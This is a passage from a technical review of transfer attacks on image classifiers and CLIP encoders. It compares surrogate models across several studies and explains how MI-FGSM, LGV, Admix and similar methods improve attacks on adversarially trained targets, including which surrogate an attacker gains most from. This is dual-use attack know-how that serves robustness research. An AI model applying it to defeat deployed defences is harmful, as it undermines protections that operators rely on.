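|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 56.1% | 50.0% |
| An adversarially trained copy | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| The undefended copy, A_nat | 85.6% | 86.0% |

A 20-step PGD attack using the target's own weights reduced accuracy further, to 45.8%, a loss of 41.5 percentage points. FGSM examples from A_nat lowered the target's accuracy by 1.7 points, about 4% as much, and PGD examples from A_nat lowered it by 1.3 points.

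Mądry and colleagues report in their introduction that the network is more than 64% accurate under black-box attacks. That figure is for attacks that use an adversarially trained copy of the network as the surrogate. When the attacker has only an undefended surrogate, accuracy is about 86%.

They also compared targets with the same architecture but different training. In the table below, the surrogate is always an undefended network of that architecture, and the attack is always 7-step PGD.

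| Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer | Accuracy under white-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Trained on FGSM examples | 90.3% | 56.5% | 0.0% |
| Trained on PGD examples | 87.3% | 86.0% | 50.0% |

The transferred examples lowered the accuracy of the FGSM-trained network by 33.8 points and that of the PGD-trained network by 1.3. Since both networks faced the same kind of surrogate and attack, the difference must come from the examples used in training. Network size mattered much less, as a PGD-trained network one-tenth as wide lost 1.5 points to the same kind of surrogate.

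The MNIST experiments are less informative here because they include no undefended copy of the target. At ε = 0.3, the adversarially trained network labelled 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Adversarial examples from an independently trained copy lowered its accuracy to 95.7%, and those from a network of a different design lowered it to 95.4%. Mądry and colleagues don't state how they trained the network of a different design. If it was undefended, the transfer attack reduced accuracy by about a third as much as the white-box attack (3.4 versus 9.5 points), a much larger share than on CIFAR-10.

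An attacker who doesn't know about the defense would probably use PGD, since it fools the original model on nearly every picture. The PGD result on CIFAR-10 is therefore a reasonable estimate for a zero-knowledge attacker, at least if the defender trained the new model from scratch. Attacks designed to transfer seem to do a little better. In Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the best attack from undefended surrogates added an average of 4.61 points of error.

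### How attackers improve transfer

An iterated attack can overfit to its surrogate. Its later steps exploit details of the surrogate's loss that other networks don't share, so the example becomes more effective against the surrogate but not against other networks. Each method below changes a different part of the attack to prevent this. The settings are the ones Djilani and colleagues used in their ImageNet tests.

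Momentum changes the direction of each step. Where PGD follows the sign of the current gradient, MI-FGSM follows the sign of a running total:

gₜ = μ · gₜ₋₁ + ∇ₓ L / ‖∇ₓ L‖₁

The division scales each gradient so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1. With μ = 1, early gradients count as much as recent ones. Suppose one colour value has a scaled gradient of +0.003 at the first step and −0.001 at the second. PGD would raise the value and then lower it, whereas MI-FGSM would add the two gradients to get +0.002 and raise the value both times.

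Input transformation attacks compute the gradient on an altered copy of the picture. At each step, DI-FGSM has a 50% chance of randomly resizing and padding the picture. The perturbation then has to work at slightly different sizes and positions, so it depends less on how the surrogate responds to exact pixel locations. Djilani and colleagues' version of TI-FGSM does this too, and also smooths the gradient by replacing each entry with a weighted average of the entries in a 15-by-15 square around it.

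Variance tuning corrects the gradient using nearby points. At each step, VMI-FGSM computes the gradient at the current picture and at five random points around it. It measures how the nearby gradients differ from the one at the picture and adds that difference to the gradient at the next step. The attack then follows the slope of the loss over a small region, which is more likely to be similar in another network than the slope at a single point. Ten steps take 60 gradient computations instead of 10. A variant, VNI-FGSM, computes the gradient at a point further along the current direction.

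Admix blends other images into the input image before computing the gradient. At each step it makes three mixtures, each with a 20% share of a randomly chosen image, and uses several rescaled copies of each mixture. Ten steps require 150 gradient computations.

LGV (large geometric vicinity) changes the surrogate but not the attack. The attacker trains the surrogate for five more passes through the data, using a high learning rate to keep the weights from settling, and saves the weights eight times per pass. The attack then uses the resulting 40 networks in place of the original one. Besides a downloaded model, the attacker needs training data and enough computing power to train on it.

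### Nine attacks on ImageNet

Djilani and colleagues posted their comparison in December 2024 and revised it in February 2026. They ran the seven attacks described above and two others, Ghost and UAP. Ghost randomly varies the strength of the surrogate's skip connections, which carry signals past some of its layers. UAP adds the same perturbation to every picture.

Djilani and colleagues used an undefended WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate. They first attacked two ResNet-50 networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained, using the 5,000 ImageNet images from RobustBench, a budget of 4/255 and, for every attack except UAP, ten steps. They then attacked other robust models with the same settings. The table shows success rates, apparently as a share of the images that the target originally classified correctly.

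| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust WideResNet-50-2 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.77% | 1.68% | 1.34% | 0.56% |
| DI-FGSM | 71.31% | 2.20% | 1.99% | 0.85% |
| TI-FGSM | 43.59% | 2.81% | 2.78% | 1.14% |
| VMI-FGSM | 66.79% | 1.89% | 1.48% | 0.55% |
| VNI-FGSM | 68.00% | 1.72% | 1.59% | 0.64% |
| Admix | 77.90% | 2.68% | 2.12% | 0.87% |
| Ghost | 64.53% | 1.69% | 1.49% | 0.49% |
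| UAP | 8.89% | 1.02% | 0.93% | 0.21% |
| LGV | 90.11% | 2.92% | 2.58% | 1.03% |
| AutoAttack (white-box) | – | 43.84% | 42.87% | 25.98% |

LGV fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on nine in ten pictures and the robust one on about three in a hundred. The robust network's published accuracy implies that it classified roughly 3,100 of the 5,000 clean pictures correctly. Of those, LGV would have fooled it on about 90 and AutoAttack on about 1,360.

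Some of those 90 successes probably didn't depend much on the surrogate's gradient at each picture. UAP, which adds the same perturbation to every picture, succeeded on about 30. The table has no result for random noise, so we can't tell how many of the target's answers would have changed under random noise of this size.

The methods for improving transfer also helped much less on robust targets. Switching from MI-FGSM to LGV raised the success rate by 32 points on the undefended ResNet-50 and by 1.2 points on the robust one. The ranking changed too, with TI-FGSM going from second-weakest on the undefended network to second-strongest on the robust one. The best attacks on the robust ResNet-50 were within 0.3 points of each other, or fewer than ten pictures, so their exact order means little.

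The robust WideResNet-50-2 has the same architecture as the surrogate, so this pair is the closest in the experiment to an attack from F on F′. The shared architecture gave the attacker no visible advantage, since every attack succeeded slightly less often on this target than on the robust ResNet-50.

The paper gives conflicting figures for two results. LGV's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 is 2.92% in one table and 1.33% in another, both far below AutoAttack's 43.84%. Admix's success rate on the undefended ResNet-50 at 4/255 appears as both 77.90% and 99.95%. The higher value is probably a mistake, because the same attack reached only 98.28% with four times the perturbation budget.

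The paper's introduction also reports that LGV's success rate drops from 87.39% against an undefended ResNet-50 to 2.17% against a robust ResNet-18. These targets differ in architecture as well as training, but the comparison between two ResNet-50 networks shows almost the same drop, so the conclusion holds. The introduction's figures come from a different surrogate, an undefended WideResNet-101-2, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular network.

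Using more undefended surrogates didn't help much either. Djilani and colleagues tested BASES, which attacks an ensemble of ten undefended networks and adjusts their weights using the target's answers. It succeeded on 81.08% of pictures against the undefended ResNet-50 and 2.83% against the robust one, about the same as LGV, which uses no queries. Square Attack, which uses the target's answers and no surrogate, reached 16.05% on the robust network with up to 1,000 queries per picture. An attacker who has only undefended models but can query the target would therefore do much better by searching directly than by using the models.

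### Larger models and larger budgets

Swin-L, in the last column of the table, is one of four large networks that combine adversarial training with heavy data augmentation and extensive pretraining. No transfer attack from an undefended surrogate succeeded on more than 1.14% of images against any of the four, while AutoAttack succeeded on 26–28%.

Model size made almost no difference within this group. The strongest transfer attack reached 1.04% on ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million parameters, and 1.07% on ConvNeXt-L, with 198 million. Djilani and colleagues conclude that large-scale data augmentation is the best defence against black-box attacks. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation, though, because these networks also differ from the ResNets in architecture, pretraining and other parts of the training procedure.

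They also suggest that a model's robustness to AutoAttack is a useful guide to its robustness to black-box attacks. This works for broad comparisons, such as Swin-L against ResNet-50, but less well for similar models. AutoAttack fooled a robust ResNet-18 more often than the robust ResNet-50 (50.53% vs. 43.84%), but the black-box attack LGV fooled the ResNet-18 less often (2.27% vs. 2.92%).

All these results use a budget of 4/255. The next table shows results at larger budgets for TI-FGSM, the strongest of the transfer attacks on both robust targets at 16/255.

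| Target | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 43.59% | 66.35% | 83.53% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 2.81% | 5.62% | 17.95% |
| Robust Swin-L | 1.14% | 2.43% | 6.84% |

The attack's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 doubled when the perturbation budget doubled, then more than tripled when the budget doubled again. With 10 steps, it still reached only 17.95% at 16/255, four times the standard budget. Using 50 steps raised that rate only to 20.32% and barely changed the rate on Swin-L.

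Djilani and colleagues report AutoAttack results only at 4/255, so we can't calculate what share of the possible damage transfer attacks do at 16/255. The 17.95% shows that an undefended surrogate becomes a real threat to the ResNet-50 at 16/255, but a white-box attack at the same budget might succeed on nearly every picture.

### A defence with an undefended model inside it

One of the nine robust models in the comparison was much easier to fool by transfer than expected from its AutoAttack result. It uses a nonlinear rule to mix the outputs of an adversarially trained network and a normally trained one. The aim is to keep the robustness of the first and the accuracy of the second on clean images.

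AutoAttack succeeded on 25.48% of images against this mixture, the lowest rate for any of the nine models. But in most cases, transfer attacks from undefended surrogates succeeded two to four times as often against the mixture as against Swin-L. MI-FGSM reached 2.03% on the mixture and 0.56% on Swin-L, and VNI-FGSM reached 2.48% and 0.64%. Several attacks also succeeded more often against the mixture than against the robust ResNet-50, although AutoAttack fools the ResNet-50 far more often. BASES, which uses ten undefended surrogates, reached 4.77% on the mixture and 2.83% on the ResNet-50.

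Djilani and colleagues suggest that the attacks succeed because the mixture contains a normal network, which resembles the surrogates. They didn't test this by removing the normal network, but another of their results supports it. When they ran MI-FGSM on a robust surrogate instead, the mixture became slightly harder to fool than Swin-L (7.59% compared with 8.94%). The mixture's extra weakness therefore seems specific to attacks from undefended surrogates.

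This could also explain why AutoAttack missed the problem. Suppose the hardened network classifies a picture correctly but without much confidence. A white-box attack can probably make it misclassify the picture directly, so the normal network makes little difference to the result. A transferred example hardly affects the hardened network, but it may make the normal network confidently choose a wrong answer, and the mixture then follows the normal network because it is more confident.

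The success rates are still low, and the difference shrinks at larger budgets. With TI-FGSM at 16/255, the mixture's rate was 7.52% and Swin-L's was 6.84%. But Djilani and colleagues' surrogate was a different network from the normal half of the mixture. If a company built a mixture from its published model F, an attacker could download F and have the exact weights of one component, so these attacks would probably work better.

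### Image encoders fine-tuned from a public model

In all the experiments so far, the surrogate and the target appear to come from separate training runs. Recent work on CLIP covers the case where the defender instead fine-tunes the published weights.

CLIP is a pair of networks that OpenAI released, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each converts its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions close together. Developers often use the image encoder as the visual part of a larger model that describes images or answers questions about them.

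TeCoA and FARE are two hardened versions of CLIP's image encoder that start from its original weights and continue with adversarial training. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes how they differ. TeCoA trains the encoder to classify perturbed pictures correctly, which makes it much more robust but worse on kinds of pictures outside the fine-tuning data and when used inside larger models. FARE is meant to make the encoder robust while preserving the original CLIP's embeddings. A FARE encoder is therefore about as close as a hardened model could be to the original CLIP that an attacker downloaded.

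*VEAttack* (2025) tests adversarial examples computed on the original CLIP against TeCoA and FARE. The attack changes an image to minimize the cosine similarity between the encoder's features for each patch and those for the same patch in the clean image. An attacker needs only the encoder, not the language model that reads its features. The experiment used 100 PGD steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice the budget TeCoA and FARE were trained to withstand.

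The targets were LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo-9B, which can caption images. The scores below use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches the ones people wrote for the same image. Higher scores are better and can exceed 100.

| Captioning model and its encoder | Clean pictures | Attack computed on the original CLIP | Attack computed on the model's own encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
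| LLaVA, TeCoA | 88.3 | 92.2 | 25.3 |
| LLaVA, FARE | 102.4 | 100.4 | 48.6 |
| OpenFlamingo, original CLIP | 79.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| OpenFlamingo, TeCoA | 66.9 | 70.7 | 20.8 |
| OpenFlamingo, FARE | 74.1 | 78.1 | 36.4 |

The attack ruined the captions when the model used the original CLIP and had no clear effect when it used a hardened version. Three of the four hardened models scored higher under attack than on clean pictures, but the clean scores cover all the pictures and the attacked scores cover a random 500, which may have been easier to describe. This mismatch could hide a loss of a few points, but not one as large as the white-box attacks caused.

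The hardened encoders therefore resisted adversarial examples computed on the original, even though they were fine-tuned from its published weights. This is the best evidence here on the case where a company publishes F and fine-tunes it into F′. However, it comes from a single attack that used none of the methods for improving transfer, and the task was captioning, not classification. A stronger transfer attack might be more effective.

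*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tests a stronger transfer attack on CLIP. The attack searches for a single perturbation that works on every image, using up to 64 undefended CLIP encoders as surrogates. At each step, it focuses on the encoders that the perturbation has not yet fooled. With all 64 surrogates and an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255, the perturbation removed an average of 75.6% of the accuracy of nine other undefended encoders across eight classification datasets.

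The same paper also finds that ℓ2 perturbations and adversarial patches, which concentrate the change in one part of the picture, are more effective than ℓ∞ perturbations against adversarially fine-tuned encoders. Training within an ℓ∞ budget gives no guarantee against either, so a defender who tests transfer only under that norm could miss the better attack. But with the full set of surrogates, both were also more effective than ℓ∞ perturbations on undefended encoders, at 89.7% for ℓ2 perturbations and 96.0% for patches, so part of their advantage may come from making larger changes to the picture.

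## Attacks from an adversarially trained surrogate

An attacker who knows or suspects that the target is adversarially trained can use an adversarially trained surrogate. At the standard budgets, this makes transfer attacks on robust targets several times more damaging, often reaching a third to a half of the damage of a white-box attack. Against undefended targets, adversarially trained surrogates usually do much worse than undefended surrogates, although one large study found the opposite. It is also unclear whether more robust surrogates produce stronger attacks.

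### Training the surrogate like the target

Mądry and colleagues showed in 2017 that attacks transfer better to an adversarially trained classifier when the surrogate is also adversarially trained. On their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD examples from an adversarially trained copy reduced accuracy 56% as much as the 20-step white-box attack did, and those from an undefended copy reduced it 3% as much. The adversarially trained copy had the target's architecture, training method and training data, and few adversaries with limited knowledge would have a surrogate that similar.

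*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* applied the same idea to weaker targets, 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks trained either normally or with Kurakin and colleagues' one-step method. The surrogates were new copies of these networks, trained from different random weights. The attacks used ε = 16/255, the largest perturbation in the one-step training, and took either a single FGSM step or 20 steps of 1/255 each. The table shows the target's accuracy.

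| Target | One step, undefended surrogate | One step, hardened surrogate | 20 steps, undefended surrogate | 20 steps, hardened surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 16.2% | 31.6% | 2.7% | 60.1% |
| One-step training | 66.7% | 82.7% | 55.8% | 28.5% |

The 20-step attack worked best when the surrogate and the target had the same kind of training. The one-step attack worked better from the undefended surrogate against both targets, likely because networks with one-step adversarial training produce weak one-step examples, as Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network did.

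Training the surrogate by the same method as the target stopped helping the attack in deeper networks. A 110-layer target with one-step training labelled 92.3% of clean pictures correctly. Under the iterated attack, its accuracy was 70.5% with an undefended surrogate and 73.2% with a surrogate that also had one-step training. The researchers suggest that larger networks can more easily end up in different states, even with identical training. In support, they found that perturbations from separately initialized networks were less correlated when the networks were deeper.

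Examples from a surrogate hardened differently, with ensemble adversarial training, were far more effective and cut the same target's accuracy to 27.9%. This was the best surrogate in the experiment, so an attacker who copied the target's training exactly would have used a weaker one.

One hardened target was more vulnerable to the undefended surrogate than to any of the six hardened ones. Its accuracy was 56.4% under attack from the undefended surrogate and at least 61.1% under attack from the others. The researchers had trained this target on iterated examples from another hardened network, a method they call cascade adversarial training.

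All these targets were weak by later standards. The white-box iterated attack cut the accuracy of the 110-layer network with one-step training to 9.2% at ε = 4/255, while the best transfer attack cut it to 27.9% with four times that budget. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well transfer attacks work against targets that resist multi-step attacks.

### Gains at the standard budgets

Fenaux and colleagues made the comparison on much stronger targets. Their study covers nine attacks and 181 models, at RobustBench's usual budgets. The table gives the excess error averaged over 66 defended targets for CIFAR-10 and 17 for ImageNet. For each dataset, the robust surrogate is the model with the median robust accuracy.

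| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended surrogate | CIFAR-10, robust surrogate | ImageNet, undefended surrogate | ImageNet, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNI-FGSM | 3.40 | 17.19 | 1.67 | 8.07 |
| PGN | 3.74 | 16.02 | 1.88 | 7.66 |
| Admix | 4.25 | 15.56 | 2.15 | 7.61 |
| AutoAttack, run on the surrogate | 1.59 | 12.77 | 0.92 | 4.75 |
| OPS | 4.61 | 10.12 | 3.67 | 6.77 |
| LGV | 3.06 | 6.37 | 1.94 | 2.54 |
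| CDTP | 1.03 | 1.65 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| BIA | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 | −0.20 |
| SSAH | 0.14 | 0.52 | 1.46 | −0.15 |
| Mean | 2.54 | 9.00 | 1.70 | 4.22 |

VNI-FGSM did about five times as much damage on both datasets with a robust surrogate as with an undefended one. OPS was the strongest attack from undefended surrogates on both datasets, but VNI-FGSM overtook it when both attacks used the median robust model as their surrogate. A benchmark that uses only undefended surrogates would therefore understate the danger and misidentify the strongest attack.

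BIA and SSAH are exceptions. On ImageNet, both did slightly better with undefended surrogates, and their excess errors with the median robust surrogate were slightly negative. They were the weakest attacks overall, with excess errors of at most 1.5 points on defended ImageNet models, so an attacker would have little reason to use either.

Robust surrogates were less effective than undefended ones against undefended targets. Switching to a robust surrogate reduced VNI-FGSM's excess error from 79.57 to 23.84 points on CIFAR-10 and from 33.94 to 10.62 on ImageNet. Averaged over the nine attacks, even the best of three robust surrogates produced 49 points less excess error than undefended surrogates on CIFAR-10 and 25 points less on ImageNet.

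White-box AutoAttack lowers the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the network from Mądry and colleagues by about 43 points at the same budget, and the 17.19-point average is 40% of that. Many newer models lose less to AutoAttack (the most robust one in Bunzel's count loses about 18 points), so the average share across the 66 targets is probably higher than 40%. On ImageNet, the robust models in RobustBlack lose roughly 20 to 29 points to AutoAttack. VNI-FGSM's 8.07 points would be between 28% and 40% of that, compared with 6% to 8% from an undefended surrogate.

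Fenaux and colleagues ran each attack from the undefended models its inventors had specified, where available, and otherwise from a default set. The robust surrogates had different architectures from these models, so the gap could partly reflect architecture rather than training.

Djilani and colleagues removed most of that problem by using two versions of the same architecture, WideResNet-101-2, one adversarially trained and one undefended. At 4/255, switching to the robust version raised success rates on robust targets by an average of 6.42 points (their introduction gives 6.49). Against Swin-L, the most robust target in the study, the Ghost attack's success rate rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. But against an undefended ResNet-50, Ghost's rate fell from 49.36% to 17.95%. Across all the attacks, undefended surrogates did 35.19 points better on that target.

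BASES had the largest result on Swin-L, rising from 1.26% with undefended surrogates to 12.55% with robust ones. It also queries the target, so it is not a pure transfer attack. The comparison also favours BASES because one of the robust surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller model of the same design that the same team had trained with the same kind of defence. An attacker could download Swin-B, so the result is realistic for this target, but it is weaker evidence about targets with no closely related model on a public leaderboard.

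With robust surrogates, BASES reached 48% of AutoAttack's white-box success rate on Swin-L, up from 5%. Ghost, which makes no queries, reached 31%, up from 2%. Ghost's absolute success rate of 8.16% is close to the 8.65% that Square Attack achieves by querying the target directly, so against this model, using a good robust surrogate worked about as well as using Square Attack's whole query budget.

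The two studies draw different lessons from similar numbers. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier work severely underestimated transfer attacks on defended models. Djilani and colleagues say that adding a robust surrogate may not be a suitable way to adapt an attack, because the best success rate on Swin-L is only about 12.5% and the robust surrogate does worse against undefended targets. Each conclusion is right for the comparison that study makes. A 12.55% success rate is low for an attacker who needs one particular image to work, but losing half the protection is serious for a defender who kept the weights secret to prevent white-box attacks.

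Attackers who don't know how the defender trained the target still seem to get a good part of the benefit by downloading an unrelated robust model. The 56% from Mądry and colleagues' near-identical copy is higher than the shares on ImageNet, but the targets and attacks differ too much to show how much knowing the training method helps.

### LGV and the attacker who isn't sure

In both studies, LGV behaves differently from the other strong attacks. Both teams suspect that LGV's extra, non-adversarial training makes a robust surrogate less robust.

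Test results fit that explanation. In Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, LGV with the most robust surrogate caused 89.50 points of excess error on undefended targets, almost as much as the 92.45 points with an undefended surrogate. No other attack using a robust surrogate came close to that result. But on defended targets, switching to the robust surrogate raised LGV's excess error only from 3.06 to 3.80 points. Djilani and colleagues also found that LGV succeeded against the undefended ResNet-50 on 81.34% of images with a robust surrogate and 87.39% with an undefended one. LGV and UAP were the only attacks that did not consistently gain at least 2 points on robust targets.

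This could make LGV useful to an attacker who can't tell whether the target is defended. With the median robust surrogate on CIFAR-10, LGV caused 85.91 points of excess error on undefended targets, only 6.5 points below the best result on those targets. It caused 6.37 points on defended targets, more than any attack achieved from an undefended surrogate. Going by these averages, LGV from a robust surrogate would be the best choice if the attacker believes the target has between about a 67% and 85% chance of being defended. Below that range, Admix or LGV from an undefended surrogate does better, and above it, VNI-FGSM from a robust surrogate does.

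The compromise is less attractive on ImageNet. LGV from the most robust surrogate caused a drop of 31.93 points on undefended targets and 4.13 on defended ones, while OPS from undefended surrogates caused drops of 43.74 and 3.67. By choosing LGV with the robust surrogate, the attacker would lose nearly 12 points against undefended targets and gain about half a point against defended ones.

### Attacks far beyond the training budget

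*Defense That Attacks* reports the most striking figures in favour of robust surrogates. The researchers adversarially trained 36 ImageNet models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. They used free adversarial training, which is similar to multi-step training but needs less computation. It uses each batch four times in a row, and each gradient computation both updates the weights and moves the perturbation one step further.

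For the transfer tests, they chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an undefended and an adversarially trained version. They computed the examples with momentum integrated gradients (MIG). Where PGD uses the gradient at the current picture, MIG averages the gradient over darkened copies of it:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ xᵢ · (1/s) · Σₖ ∂f(k·x/s)/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, s

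Here f is the model's output, xᵢ is one colour value, and s = 20 is the number of copies. The first copy has one twentieth of the picture's brightness, and the last is the picture itself. The attack then adds up these averages over its steps, as MI-FGSM does with gradients, and changes each colour value according to the sign of the total.

The published matrix gives the target's accuracy under attack, averaged over 32 pairs of models and 2,000 images. The clean accuracy below comes from the study's detailed results, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

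| Surrogate and target | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy | Excess error | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to robust | 13.16% | 64.3% | 51.2 points | 80% |
| Undefended to robust | 48.09% | 64.3% | 16.2 points | 25% |
| Robust to undefended | 26.58% | 78.3% | 51.7 points | 66% |
| Undefended to undefended | 32.88% | 78.3% | 45.4 points | 58% |

Against robust targets, robust surrogates did about three times as much damage as undefended surrogates, and they did more damage in all 32 pairs. This agrees with the other studies. *Defense That Attacks* also concludes that robust models are more vulnerable to each other's attacks than undefended models are, but this conclusion depends on how damage is measured. The robust targets were 14 points less accurate before the attack. When damage is measured by excess error, robust surrogates did as much damage to undefended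 targets as to robust ones.

The researchers trained the robust models at ε = 2/255 but attacked them at 16/255, eight times that budget, so an accuracy of 13.16% doesn't mean that adversarial training failed to protect them at the budget they were trained for.

The study has no white-box results at 16/255, but its results at smaller budgets indicate how much damage such an attack could do. Under 20-step white-box PGD, the eight robust targets averaged about 36% accuracy at ε = 2/255 and 10% at 5/255. The white-box attack thus did more damage than the robust surrogates with less than a third of their budget. At 16/255, it would presumably reduce accuracy to almost zero. On that assumption, the robust surrogates did about 80% of the possible damage and the undefended ones about 25%. Both shares are higher than at the standard budgets, which suggests that keeping the weights secret protects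 a classifier less when the attacker can make large changes.

Attacks also worked better when the surrogate and target had the same type of architecture. When both were robust convolutional networks, the target's accuracy fell to 9.0% on average. It fell to 19.3% with convolutional surrogates and a vision transformer target, and to 23.8% when these roles were reversed. The one pair of robust transformers gave 6.9% according to the detailed results, although the study's text gives 11.95%. A robust surrogate from a different family was still much more effective than an undefended surrogate from the same family. For example, attacks from an undefended DenseNet-121 reduced the robust DenseNet-201's accuracy to 46.6%, whereas attacks from a robust vision transformer reduced it to 25.1%.

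### Do robust surrogates also fool undefended targets better?

On undefended targets, the three studies disagree about the direction of the effect.

| | Fenaux and colleagues | Djilani and colleagues | *Defense That Attacks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust surrogates on ImageNet | RobustBench models for 4/255 | RobustBench models for 4/255 | Trained at 2/255 |
| Attack budget on ImageNet | 4/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
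| Attacks | Nine, not including MIG | Transfer attacks and two hybrids, not including MIG | MIG |
| Damage to undefended targets when a robust surrogate replaces an undefended one | At least 25 points less | 35 points less | 6 points more |

The different ways of measuring damage can't explain this. Each study tests both kinds of surrogate against the same undefended targets, so clean errors cancel out in the comparison. The remaining possible explanations are the attack budget, the strength of the surrogate's training, and the attack itself.

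A large budget alone doesn't seem to be enough. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, the iterated attack also used 16/255, and the hardened surrogate still did far worse against the undefended target (60.1% target accuracy compared with 2.7%). However, that surrogate had trained on perturbations of up to 16/255. The attack may have to go well beyond the surrogate's training budget before a hardened surrogate has the advantage, but only *Defense That Attacks* tested such a case.

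The four surrogates in that study were also only mildly robust, keeping between 7% and 14% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 4/255. The least robust leaderboard model that Djilani and colleagues tested, a ResNet-18, keeps 25.32% at the same budget under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Djilani and colleagues distinguish their "extremely robust" models from the mildly robust ones that Zhang and colleagues studied in 2024, and describe the two sets of findings as complementary. All three studies could be right if a little robustness in the surrogate makes perturbations more general but a lot of it makes them less suited to undefended networks.

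LGV offers some support for this, because a robust surrogate that had probably lost much of its robustness did almost as well as an undefended one, though never better. The other evidence from Fenaux and colleagues goes against this. Of their three robust surrogates for each dataset, the least robust did the least damage to undefended targets on average (14.72 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.36 on ImageNet). That surrogate may still have been too robust to show the effect, or its architecture may have made its attacks weaker.

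The attack is the hardest factor to rule out, because only one of the three studies used MIG. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on two datasets. Of these 18 cases, only SSAH on CIFAR-10 did more damage to undefended targets when the surrogate was robust, at up to 9.70 points compared with 3.28. So a reversal can depend on the attack, but SSAH was weak from every surrogate.

None of the three studies changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed. Mild training combined with a large budget looks like the best explanation for now. A simple but compute-intensive test would be to run MIG at both 4/255 and 16/255 from surrogates of the same architecture trained at 0, 2/255 and 4/255.

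In *Defense That Attacks*, the robust surrogate did better on undefended targets in 27 of the 32 pairs. Four of the five exceptions were pairs of closely related models, such as DenseNet-121 attacking DenseNet-201 and EfficientNet-B0 attacking EfficientNet-B7. An attacker whose undefended surrogate is closely related to an undefended target would therefore gain nothing from adversarially training the surrogate. This applies to someone who downloads F while the company is still running F or a slightly larger version of it.

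### Does a more robust surrogate attack better?

Fenaux and colleagues tested whether an attacker gains by choosing a more robust surrogate. They ranked their defended CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, divided the list into ten equal groups, and used one randomly chosen model from each group to attack all the other defended models. For each of the nine attack methods, they calculated the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and how much damage its attacks did. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, which led them to conclude that the surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor.

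Ten surrogates are too few to support a conclusion that firm. With ten data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5% level. A measured value of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. The experiment does show that robustness alone doesn't determine how well a surrogate works, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

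In the same study's main results, the least robust surrogate did worse than the median one on both datasets for the four attacks that worked best against defended targets (Admix, VNI-FGSM, OPS and PGN). With VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, for instance, it caused 10.33 points of excess error, compared with 17.19 for the median surrogate and 15.56 for the most robust one. So making a surrogate more robust may help only up to a point. But the study used only one model per dataset at each level of robustness, and the three models differ in other ways.

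On CIFAR-10, the least robust of the three surrogates worked best for LGV, CDTP, BIA and SSAH. These cases matter less to an attacker, because LGV retrains its surrogate and the other three attacks are weak. But they can make an average over all nine attacks hide a relationship that holds for the useful attacks.

Other results are equally inconclusive. In *Defense That Attacks*, the four robust surrogates rank in the same order by white-box accuracy at 4/255 as by the damage they did to robust targets, with EfficientNet-B0 first and the small vision transformer last. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match 1 time in 24, and the transformer's last place has another explanation, since seven of the eight targets were convolutional networks.

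The 110-layer networks in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* show no such order. The training method that gave the best white-box accuracy at ε = 4/255 (42.5%) produced the least effective surrogate, whose attacks left the one-step target 80.8% accurate. Ensemble adversarial training gave only 21.1% white-box accuracy but produced the most effective surrogate by far. These were weak models attacked at a large budget, so the results don't establish whether the order holds for RobustBench models. They show that two hardening methods can produce surrogates that differ greatly in effectiveness for reasons that white-box accuracy doesn't capture.

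Djilani and colleagues advise attackers to match the surrogate's level of robustness to the target's. Their experiment supports using a robust surrogate against a robust target and an undefended surrogate against an undefended target. It only compared robust surrogates with undefended ones, so it doesn't show that an attacker should choose a moderately robust surrogate for a moderately robust target.

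An attacker facing an adversarially trained target has little reason to seek out the most robust surrogate available. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, the median model on the leaderboard did about as well as the top one, with an average excess error of 9.00 points against 8.27 on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 against 4.38 on ImageNet. If the attacker knows or can guess the target's architecture, a robust surrogate from the same family is probably a better choice.

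## Why the surrogate's training changes what transfers

Perturbations computed on an undefended surrogate do only a few percent of the possible damage to a strongly trained target at the standard budgets, while those computed on an adversarially trained surrogate often do a third or more. There are two main explanations. One is that the undefended surrogate's loss gradients point in different directions from the target's, and the other is that the two models use different patterns to recognize a picture. Both can be true, because models that use different patterns will probably also have different gradients.

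### The angle between two gradients

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* defines the transferability of an adversarial example as the target's loss on it, and derives a simple approximation for how much that loss rises. Write ĝ for the gradient of the surrogate's loss at a clean picture, and g for the gradient of the target's loss at the same picture. A small perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about

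ΔL ≈ δ · g

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The attacker doesn't have g, so they choose the δ that raises the surrogate's loss the most. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, this is a step of length ε along ĝ:

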